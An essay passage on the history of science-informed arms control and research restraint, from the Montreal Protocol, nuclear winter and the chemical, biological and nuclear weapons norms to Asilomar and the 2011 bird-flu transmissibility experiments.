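In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. NASA then confirmed the drop with satellite data that its software had flagged as possible errors, and published maps that clearly showed a hole.

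Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, with extra time for developing countries. Scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or a change in winds had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Researchers using aircraft flown from Chile that month found that ozone disappeared where chlorine monoxide was abundant, but they did not announce this until two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately disregarded the hole because its cause was uncertain. They relied instead on the general theory, proposed in 1974, that CFCs deplete ozone, which most atmospheric scientists by then accepted. The hole may still have made ministers more willing to sign.

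The prospect of substitutes and the low cost relative to the benefits also made agreement easier. In 1986 DuPont said it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies had already lost most of their spray-can business and did not want rules that applied only to them. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites a US government estimate that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion up to 2075 and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By that estimate, the United States had good reason to act even if no other country did.

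Commercial interest is only part of the explanation. DuPont resisted a complete phase-out until March 1988, and changed its position days after an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. In 1990 governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. According to the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022, ozone over Antarctica is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

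### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, *Science* published a model of the climate after a nuclear war, by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. In the model, black smoke from burning cities would absorb sunlight high in the atmosphere and leave the ground dark and cold. After a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in continental interiors would fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons exploded over cities might have severe effects.

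The model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no winds to spread the smoke unevenly and no oceans to warm the continents. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found a much milder, shorter cooling, closer to autumn than winter. They thought the original apocalyptic conclusions very unlikely but still expected failed harvests to threaten people far from the fighting. All the models also depended on the amount of smoke, which nobody could measure in advance.

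Sagan had publicised the nuclear winter findings in a popular magazine before *Science* printed them. He argued that the superpowers should reduce their arsenals below the level that could cause such a winter, which he put at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the same findings strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. Evidence that a nuclear war would be worse than people had thought could not settle whether having fewer weapons would make war less likely.

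Mikhail Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. He may well have meant it, but he was speaking years later and had also needed to cut military spending. No treaty was based on the models. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles defined the weapons it covered by their range, and START I in 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, at least three times Sagan's threshold.

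Scientists still disagree about how severely a nuclear war would affect the climate. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and after one between the United States and Russia more than five billion. A team at Los Alamos calculated in 2018 that far less soot would reach the stratosphere in a war between India and Pakistan than such estimates assume. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) and found large uncertainties, including about how much would burn and how much smoke the fires would produce. The UN General Assembly has appointed its own scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027. Britain, France and Russia voted against creating it.

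### Visibility, agreement and cost

| | Fallout | Ozone | Nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of harm | Sick fishermen; strontium-90 in milk and teeth | None observed until 1985, then maps of the hole | Only in models |
| Scientific agreement | Exposure certain; effect of small doses disputed | General theory widely accepted; cause of the hole unsettled in September 1987 | Cooling accepted in principle; its severity disputed |
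| Cost of action | Low, because tests could move underground | Moderate, and falling as substitutes appeared | Very high for states relying on large arsenals |
| Result | Partial ban, 1963 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No treaty based on it |

Governments signed both treaties while experts still disagreed about important questions, so complete scientific agreement was evidently unnecessary. It is harder to tell whether the visible harm or the small sacrifice required of governments mattered more, because both successful cases had both. Decisions within each case suggest that the size of the sacrifice mattered more. Before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, the United States banned CFCs in spray cans but not in refrigerators, although the evidence of harm was the same. The nuclear powers gave up atmospheric tests but kept the underground tests they needed to develop new weapons. Visible harm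 may have mattered mainly because it put the subject on governments' agendas.

### Scientists and mass movements

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf has studied how protest affected American arms-control policy from the 1950s to the 1980s. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) reports that protest could force a government to negotiate or to put a particular proposal first, but had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began. If the negotiators reached a treaty, campaigners could help a sympathetic president get it through the Senate. Knopf took part in the antinuclear protests of the 1980s himself, so he had no obvious reason to want to find that they had little effect on the content of agreements.

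His account fits the test ban well. Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as "Atoms for Peace", his plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology. American and foreign protest convinced his administration that it had to give priority to a halt in testing. Scientists such as Pauling and Reiss supplied much of what the protesters knew, so both groups deserve credit at this stage. During the negotiations, the seismologists and physicists, whose doubts helped keep the treaty from banning underground tests, had far more influence than the protesters. The parents who wrote to senators then helped with ratification.

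The dates show that the mass movement against nuclear weapons had its main effect without the help of nuclear winter research. In the early 1980s the movement demanded that both superpowers "freeze" their arsenals. Knopf finds that it never got the freeze but did push the Reagan administration into talks earlier than planned. Talks on intermediate-range missiles opened in November 1981 and talks on strategic weapons in June 1982, well before Sagan and his colleagues published their findings on nuclear winter.

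The Montreal Protocol had no comparable mass movement behind it. Some American consumers had stopped buying spray cans in the 1970s, but the pressure for the 1987 treaty came mostly from scientists, officials and environmental groups, and eventually from companies that wanted uniform rules. Haas's concept of an epistemic community applies more easily here than to the test ban, because scientists and officials in several countries shared a theory of what was depleting the ozone layer and a preferred policy.

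Knopf also speculates that protest can have a slower effect by making leaders spend time learning about nuclear war. If Gorbachev's recollection is accurate, nuclear winter may have influenced him this way. It would have made him more willing to negotiate but would not have determined the terms he accepted, so its influence would be hard to find in the text of a treaty.

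## How chemical, biological and nuclear weapons came to be seen as illegitimate

The test ban and the Montreal Protocol restricted activities that most governments still regarded as ordinary. But governments have come to see the use of some weapons as shameful, and will deny it even when they have done it.

Non-use alone does not show that a weapon has become illegitimate. A government may hold back out of prudence because it fears retaliation, doubts that the weapon works or worries about its allies. According to Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), a belief that something is wrong amounts to a taboo only if changes in the risks and advantages cannot easily shift it. A general who regards an ineffective weapon as taboo will still reject it after improvements that would make a merely prudent general reconsider. A leader who has no qualms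 and holds back only because he expects outrage is harder to classify, since his prudence depends on other people's belief in the taboo.

### The ban on gas, from The Hague to Geneva

At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such a shell. In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald say they think this made agreement easier, and that most delegates accepted the ban because they did not expect it to matter much. The American delegate, the naval officer Alfred Mahan, refused to join because he saw no sense in condemning gas as cruel when navies were free to drown a ship's crew at night with a torpedo. The ban applied only to wars in which every belligerent had accepted it.

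The prewar ban on poison gas collapsed with Fritz Haber's chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915. Germany argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. The Allies soon used gas too, and by the end of the war it had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers, about 1% of the military dead.

Price and Tannenwald partly credit the revival of the ban on gas to people who wanted to keep gas weapons. After the First World War, the chemical industry wanted protective tariffs and the gas-warfare departments wanted to survive, so their lobbyists in America and Britain exaggerated what future gas attacks would do. Opponents of gas repeated the same claims, and the public came to fear gas far more than the danger justified.

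At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead. Delegates accepted it partly because it seemed only to repeat earlier promises. The Washington treaty never took effect, but diplomats used its clause on gas as the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

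The Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. States could still make and own these weapons, and many reserved the right to retaliate with them, so in practice the protocol was a promise not to use them first. The American Chemical Society campaigned against the protocol, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. So in the 1920s the most influential chemists mostly opposed the norm. Hermann Staudinger, who had condemned gas during the First World War, was an exception.

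### Stigma or lack of usefulness

Sceptics reply that states ban only the weapons they do not need, and that governments gave up gas because it was not very useful. Its effects depend on the weather, it is awkward to transport, and it is unusually easy to defend against.

Price and Tannenwald argue that military experts never agreed that gas was useless, and that several armed forces judged it favourably. Their best example is the Pacific war, in which American troops fought Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. Gas would have been very effective there, and Japan could not have retaliated in kind. The United States was also not bound by the Geneva Protocol, yet it did not use gas.

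They also argue that the stigma produced some of the practical reasons for restraint. Historians often point out that armies were unprepared for gas warfare in 1939, but this was partly because many officers and politicians had found gas distasteful and had not made it a standard weapon. Why fear of retaliation deterred gas attacks also needs explaining, since both sides in Europe bombed cities despite knowing that the enemy would bomb theirs.

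This convincingly answers the claim that gas was useless, but it does not show that stigma was the main reason for restraint. Britain and Germany each had good reason to expect retaliation. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, even American gas attacks in the Pacific might have led it to use gas in Europe. The clearest evidence for Price's view therefore comes from the last three months of the war.

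The stigma also protected some people more than others. Governments had presented the rule as a standard for "civilised" nations, and Italy justified its gas attacks on Ethiopia in 1935–36 by saying that Ethiopia did not deserve to be counted as one. In 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended the use of gas against Iran by telling Europeans that they lived on "a civilized continent".

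### The Chemical Weapons Convention and later violations

Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then it said it supported the general rule against it. Price and Tannenwald contrast this with the 1920s, when an American senator could argue that blinding enemies for an hour was kinder than riddling them with shrapnel. By the 1980s governments had stopped defending gas as humane. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price suggests that states strengthened the idea that using gas was abnormal when they denied using it. But this did little for the victims. Iraq killed thousands of Kurds with gas at Halabja in March 1988, and the UN Security Council imposed no sanctions for the attack.

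The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, also bans making and possessing the weapons. Members must destroy their stocks and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also visit ordinary chemical plants. Scientists contributed more to this agreement than to the Geneva Protocol. Von Hippel reports that Pugwash working groups spent years working on the technical basis for chemical arms control, and the chemical industry, which had opposed a ban in the 1920s, helped negotiators design inspections that companies could accept.

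The end of the Cold War probably mattered at least as much. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, so they gave up little more by signing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention now has 193 members, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared.

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, perhaps as many as 1,400. In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) notes that the attack roused foreign governments in a way that more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. Under threat of an American attack, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In October 2013, Price argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) that the episode was strengthening the taboo on chemical weapons, because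 both sides in the war denied responsibility and most governments condemned the attack.

Governments evidently still find it embarrassing to admit using chemical weapons, but that does not always stop them from using them. International investigators found that Syrian forces went on using chlorine and sarin after Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States bombed Syrian targets in response in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France. The Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denies.

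### Meselson and the American renunciation of 1969

Biological weapons had a much smaller role in twentieth-century warfare, although Japan used them in China. In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent a summer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Fort Detrick, the army's centre for biological weapons. When he asked why the country wanted them, an officer told him they would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a strong reason not to develop them. The United States could already afford nuclear weapons, so it would gain little from a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, and poorer countries would learn from its research how to make biological weapons themselves.

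Meselson's case rested on American interests as well as morality, which made it easier for officials to accept. In 1967 he helped deliver a petition from about 5,000 scientists asking President Johnson to review policy on chemical and biological weapons, but it had little visible effect. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, became Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson sent him papers and discussed the subject with him. That November, Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of stocks and limited research to defence.

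Nixon had several other reasons for the decision. Thousands of sheep had died in March 1968 near an army test site in Utah after a nerve-agent trial, and Congress was asking questions. Critics abroad had objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had requested a review of the programme, and a panel of the president's science advisers recommended ending it. Many officers doubted that commanders could rely on weapons with slow and unpredictable effects, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would reply with nuclear weapons.

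The United States therefore had little to lose by giving up biological weapons. But that had been true for years, and the programme had continued. Meselson contributed by explaining why the country would be safer without a weapon that officials might otherwise have kept just in case.

Meselson's influence is easier to see in a smaller decision about toxins, poisons that living things produce but that chemists can sometimes synthesize. The November announcement left open whether it covered them, and parts of the Pentagon wanted to keep them. Meselson wrote a paper arguing that the country had no need for toxins, and Nixon renounced them in February 1970. Other advisers also recommended this to Nixon, so Meselson cannot take all the credit.

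### The 1972 Convention and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or possess biological agents or toxins except for peaceful or protective purposes. Unlike the later Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they thought the weapons had little military value, so cheating would bring little advantage.

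The Soviet Union joined the Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had urged the leadership to explore the military uses of the new molecular biology. He may also have wanted to rescue his field. Under Stalin, the authorities had suppressed genetics, and military money could pay for equipment and institutes that Soviet biology badly needed.

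From the early 1970s, much of the Soviet biological weapons programme's work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that also did some medical research. Estimates of the whole programme's peak staff run to about 60,000, including several thousand scientists. Many of them probably knew only their own part of the work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, said after moving to the United States in 1992 that he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme, and Soviet scientists had no inspection reports they could use to check this.

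In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory and consulted Meselson, who considered the meat explanation plausible for years. He had campaigned against biological weapons and may have been too willing to believe that the treaty was working. But once he was able to investigate, in 1992, he took a team to the city, interviewed victims' families and mapped where people had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and animals had died further along the same line. He and his colleagues published their findings in 1994, and few experts have since doubted that the anthrax came from the laboratory.

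By then the programme was no longer secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, had defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Soviet government hid the programme, which suggests that it knew other countries would disapprove. However, disapproval works only against what people can see. A norm without verification therefore puts honest governments at a disadvantage, because they disarm while others cheat. It also lets suspicious governments believe, as Alibek did, that everyone is cheating.

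For about fifteen years, scientists' own standards did not lead any senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme to expose it abroad. A Soviet biologist who refused to take part risked his career, and one who told foreigners risked prison or worse. The law offered little support. Bloche wrote in 2003 that no court had convicted anyone of war crimes for research leading to a banned weapon, although in 1946 a British tribunal convicted two German executives who had supplied the gas for Nazi extermination camps. The Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to prohibit such work within their borders, but a government that runs a secret programme will not prosecute its own staff.

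Even a few inspections would probably have made the Soviet programme harder to hide in the 1970s. When British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts denied doing any weapons work, but the visitors left deeply suspicious. Inspections might still have missed some things, since a laboratory can use much of the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons.

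### Talks on strengthening the Convention

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence laboratories. The objection about cheats has some merit, but the Convention has had no inspections since then.

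In December 2022 the Convention's members set up a working group to propose stronger measures, including on compliance and verification. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it had not agreed on a package by then. The group works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention using an AI-based verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work.

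Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but only about half do. The Convention's support office has a handful of staff, compared with about 500 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In recent reports, the US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of maintaining offensive biological weapons programmes, which both countries deny.

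### Tannenwald's nuclear taboo

No treaty that the nuclear powers accept bans the use of nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945. Tannenwald (1999) argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that this is partly because a norm against their use developed. Most people attribute the restraint to deterrence, but she points out that deterrence cannot explain why the United States held back when its enemy had no nuclear weapons. She defines the taboo as the belief that using them is wrong, not the fact that nobody does.

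Her test is to look at what officials said in private. If only practical considerations mattered, they should have talked about targets, stockpiles and escalation. If there was a taboo, some of them should also have said that using the bomb was wrong, or complained that other people thought so. She applied this test to the war with Japan, the Korean and Vietnam wars, and the 1991 Gulf War, in all of which American leaders could have used nuclear weapons with little fear of nuclear retaliation.

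In 1945 the few officials with moral doubts about using the bomb were the ones who had to justify themselves. Attitudes had changed by November 1950, when Chinese troops were entering the Korean War. A State Department official warned that world opinion would react very differently to an atomic attack than to a conventional one with the same military results, because people saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster". Later that month Truman implied to reporters that he was considering using the bomb, and the British prime minister hurried to Washington.

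At a meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons" would have to be destroyed. They said this to their own advisers, so they were not bluffing an enemy. They thought the distinction between atomic and other weapons was false, but still felt constrained by it.

The constraint was not absolute. In May 1953 Eisenhower's advisers approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed, and a truce a few weeks later made the attack unnecessary. Tannenwald acknowledges that luck played a part and says the taboo prevented a casual decision to use the weapons and gained time.

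The Joint Chiefs also had practical objections to using the bomb in Korea. The stockpile was small, they wanted to keep it for Europe, and they saw few good targets. Tannenwald suspects that the taboo lay behind some of these objections. Officers who favoured using the bomb tended to find suitable targets, while those who opposed it did not, and Truman's reluctance had slowed planning for its use on the battlefield. This is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to disprove, since she could trace almost any practical objection to an earlier moral one.

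American leaders never came close to using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, despite losing the war and having plenty of warheads and targets. They did fear that using them would bring China into the war. Some of their scientific advisers worried that generals might take the idea seriously. In 1966 four of them, including the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, studied the question for the Pentagon. They opposed using nuclear weapons, but their report gave only military reasons, such as the vulnerability of American bases if the other side obtained similar weapons. They evidently thought that practical arguments would persuade generals better than moral ones. The report probably did not change policy, because the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, already agreed with them.

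Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the nuclear taboo to antinuclear movements, which built it despite official American resistance. These movements relied on scientists such as Linus Pauling and on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. But some scientists worked against the taboo in the early 1950s by promoting small battlefield nuclear weapons as a more moral alternative to the hydrogen bomb. If armies had used these weapons routinely, the line between nuclear and conventional war might have disappeared.

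### The survey experiments

If there is a taboo against using nuclear weapons, people should be reluctant to use them even when they would gain something by doing so. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion* by surveying a representative sample of about 700 Americans in 2010. Respondents read a news story about a terrorist laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. The researchers varied how likely the conventional attack was to succeed.

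For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed nearly 800 Americans about a much harsher choice. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American ship and the resulting war reaches a stalemate. The president can continue the ground war, losing another 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues repeated this scenario in 2024 with 2,957 paid online participants and varied the number of American lives at risk.

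| Experiment | Situation | Preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues | Nuclear and conventional attacks both 90% likely to succeed | 19% |
| | Nuclear 90%, conventional 70% | 39% |
| | Nuclear 90%, conventional 45% | 51% |
| Sagan and Valentino | 100,000 Iranian civilians die; 20,000 soldiers saved | 56% |
| | 2 million civilians die; 20,000 soldiers saved | 48% |
| Slovic and colleagues | 100,000 civilians die; soldiers' deaths not mentioned | 14% |
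| | 100,000 civilians die; 40,000 soldiers saved | 50% |
| | 2 million civilians die; soldiers' deaths not mentioned | 15% |
| | 2 million civilians die; 40,000 soldiers saved | 36% |

If a taboo means refusing to weigh costs and benefits, most of these respondents did not treat nuclear weapons as taboo. Support for using the bomb rose sharply when it was more effective or saved more soldiers. One of Slovic's participants weighed the deaths directly, writing that "100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok". Press and colleagues found that Americans who opposed a nuclear strike did so mostly for a practical reason, the fear of setting a precedent that other countries would follow.

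The results also show some aversion to nuclear weapons themselves. When a nuclear and a conventional attack were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, about four in five people preferred the conventional one. In another version of the Iran story, 67% supported a conventional raid that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 56% supported a nuclear strike with the same death toll. The eleven-point difference is a rough measure of this aversion, and it is small compared with people's willingness to kill civilians by either means.

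Slovic and colleagues also found that people's general attitudes to punishment predicted their answers. They counted how many of eight views each person held, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held at least five were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. These views accounted for most of the difference between Republicans and Democrats. The sample was not representative of the country, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

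### Replies to the experiments

People who answer a survey face no consequences for what they say. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented scenarios leave out real political stakes, and before the 2016 election they ran an experiment using Donald Trump's actual remarks about nuclear weapons. In a real crisis, newspapers, churches, allies and opposition politicians would argue against a strike, whereas the respondents read one short article on their own.

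*Nuclear Shibboleths* makes a more theoretical criticism, that several kinds of reasoning can keep nuclear weapons unused and may lead to different results as the weapons change. Someone who objects to any nuclear weapon will also reject a small, accurate one, while someone who objects only to killing civilians might accept it if he believed it would hit only soldiers. An experiment that measures overall support cannot easily distinguish between these two objections.

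Leaders may also care about opinion abroad. Schwartz (2024) recounts that an influential American policy paper predicted in 1950 that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that more people in Western Europe would doubt it was just. He tested this kind of assumption with surveys in the United States and India, and reported in Lawfare that respondents supported nuclear use by an allied or partner country no less than use by their own. Between 37% and 54% approved of foreign use. However, none of the targets had nuclear weapons, and people might be more cautious if the target could retaliate with them. If Schwartz is right, people in friendly countries might object less than Truman's advisers feared.

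The most important reply is that the public does not decide whether to launch. Tannenwald's evidence is mainly about officials, who may have absorbed the norm more thoroughly than the public has. Reid Pauly (2018) examined records of Cold War games in which American officials and officers played out crises, and found that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Like survey respondents, the players were making imaginary decisions, but they knew more about the consequences than most respondents did.

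Russia's war in Ukraine has not settled whether the norm against nuclear weapons restrains leaders. Since 2022, Vladimir Putin has repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which has none, but he has not used them. In late 2022, American officials privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Putin may have been deterred by the American threat, reluctant to offend China, or doubtful that a nuclear strike would help him win.

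## Research pauses in biology, from recombinant DNA to mirror life

The norms against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons mainly restrain governments and armies. Since 1974 biologists have also tried to restrain their own research, usually by agreeing to pause certain experiments while the dangers are assessed. Most of these pauses were prompted more by concern about accidents than about weapons.

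### The Berg letter of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments.

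Berg's decision applied only to his own laboratory. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, using recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. Other scientists asked for samples, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up.

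Participants at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: those that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and those that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

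The letter had no legal force, yet the National Library of Medicine says scientists universally observed the pause. Nobody can verify this for every laboratory, but the pause was clearly more successful than Leo Szilard's attempt to stop physicists publishing on fission in 1939, which failed when one laboratory refused. Berg had the academy's support, and Cohen and Boyer, who had developed the technique, signed the letter. The pause covered only a few kinds of experiment and would come up for review at a planned meeting. Unlike the physicists in 1939, the biologists were not expecting a war in which an enemy might use the results.

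### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, counts about 150 people, mostly American scientists, along with officials, company representatives and 16 journalists. The main purpose was to decide how the research could resume, not whether it should.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the answer, which was to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk:

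| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are slight and can be assessed accurately | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that seem unlikely to be much more harmful | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Might produce a significant pathogen or disrupt the environment | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
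| High | Might seriously endanger staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

The participants particularly valued biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Scientists who disagreed about the danger could still agree on precautions and relax them if the danger turned out to be small. A few experiments remained on hold, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

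The NIH guidelines, released in June 1976, ranked physical containment from P1 to P4 and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, on average only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) explains that every institution that received NIH money had to comply, while private companies did so voluntarily. Members of Congress proposed laws, but none passed. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as having a key role in issuing guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

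Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were slight, and the NIH relaxed many of the rules. The pause was still reasonable, because nobody could have known this in 1974 and the delay was short.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological warfare off the agenda. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they feared an alarmist reaction and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered the subject. But the Soviet Union, which sent three scientists, was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme despite the Convention. Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* suggests that Paul Berg largely chose the delegates himself.

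Containment keeps organisms from escaping, but it doesn't stop a government from making weapons in a sealed laboratory. Still, discussing weapons at Asilomar could hardly have ended the Soviet programme, and it might have prevented agreement on safety.

The organisers also excluded the ethics of altering human genes. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the meeting focused "on the means, not the ends", as quoted by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops.

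A more serious criticism is that the scientists were trying to keep regulation in their own hands. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead, "there would be others who would step in". This gave the scientists a selfish reason to be careful, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Berg had stopped his own experiments more than three years earlier, when regulation was unlikely.

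Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest what outsiders might have done. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had argued in an open letter to the Asilomar participants that the public should take part in these decisions. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings on it (Scheffler, *Asilomar Goes Underground*, 2025). That summer the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under stricter rules than the NIH's.

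Local rules also bound companies, which soon accounted for at least 95% of the use of recombinant DNA. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had such rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. Scheffler argues that companies came to value the rules because the rules made public opposition more predictable, which reassured investors. The scientists at Asilomar probably had less to fear from outside regulation than they thought, though a badly drafted federal law might have been much harder to correct than a city's rules.

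### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025, scientists and others returned to Asilomar for an anniversary summit. Inf'OGM's *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) lists biological weapons among its themes. Participants published a collection of "entreaties" on governing biotechnology. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that each needed endorsements from only 10% of attendees, so an entreaty is not evidence of consensus.

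Imperiale and Casadevall call the original Asilomar conference and its guidelines "a remarkable success story". Critics objected to treating it as a model. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement that questioned the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the new summit. The praise for the safety rules seems fair, but their success is a weak argument for leaving such decisions to scientists, because the rules depended on the NIH's control of funding and, in Cambridge, on the city's powers.

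### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately produced bird-flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In December an American advisory board recommended that journals leave out details of the experiments.

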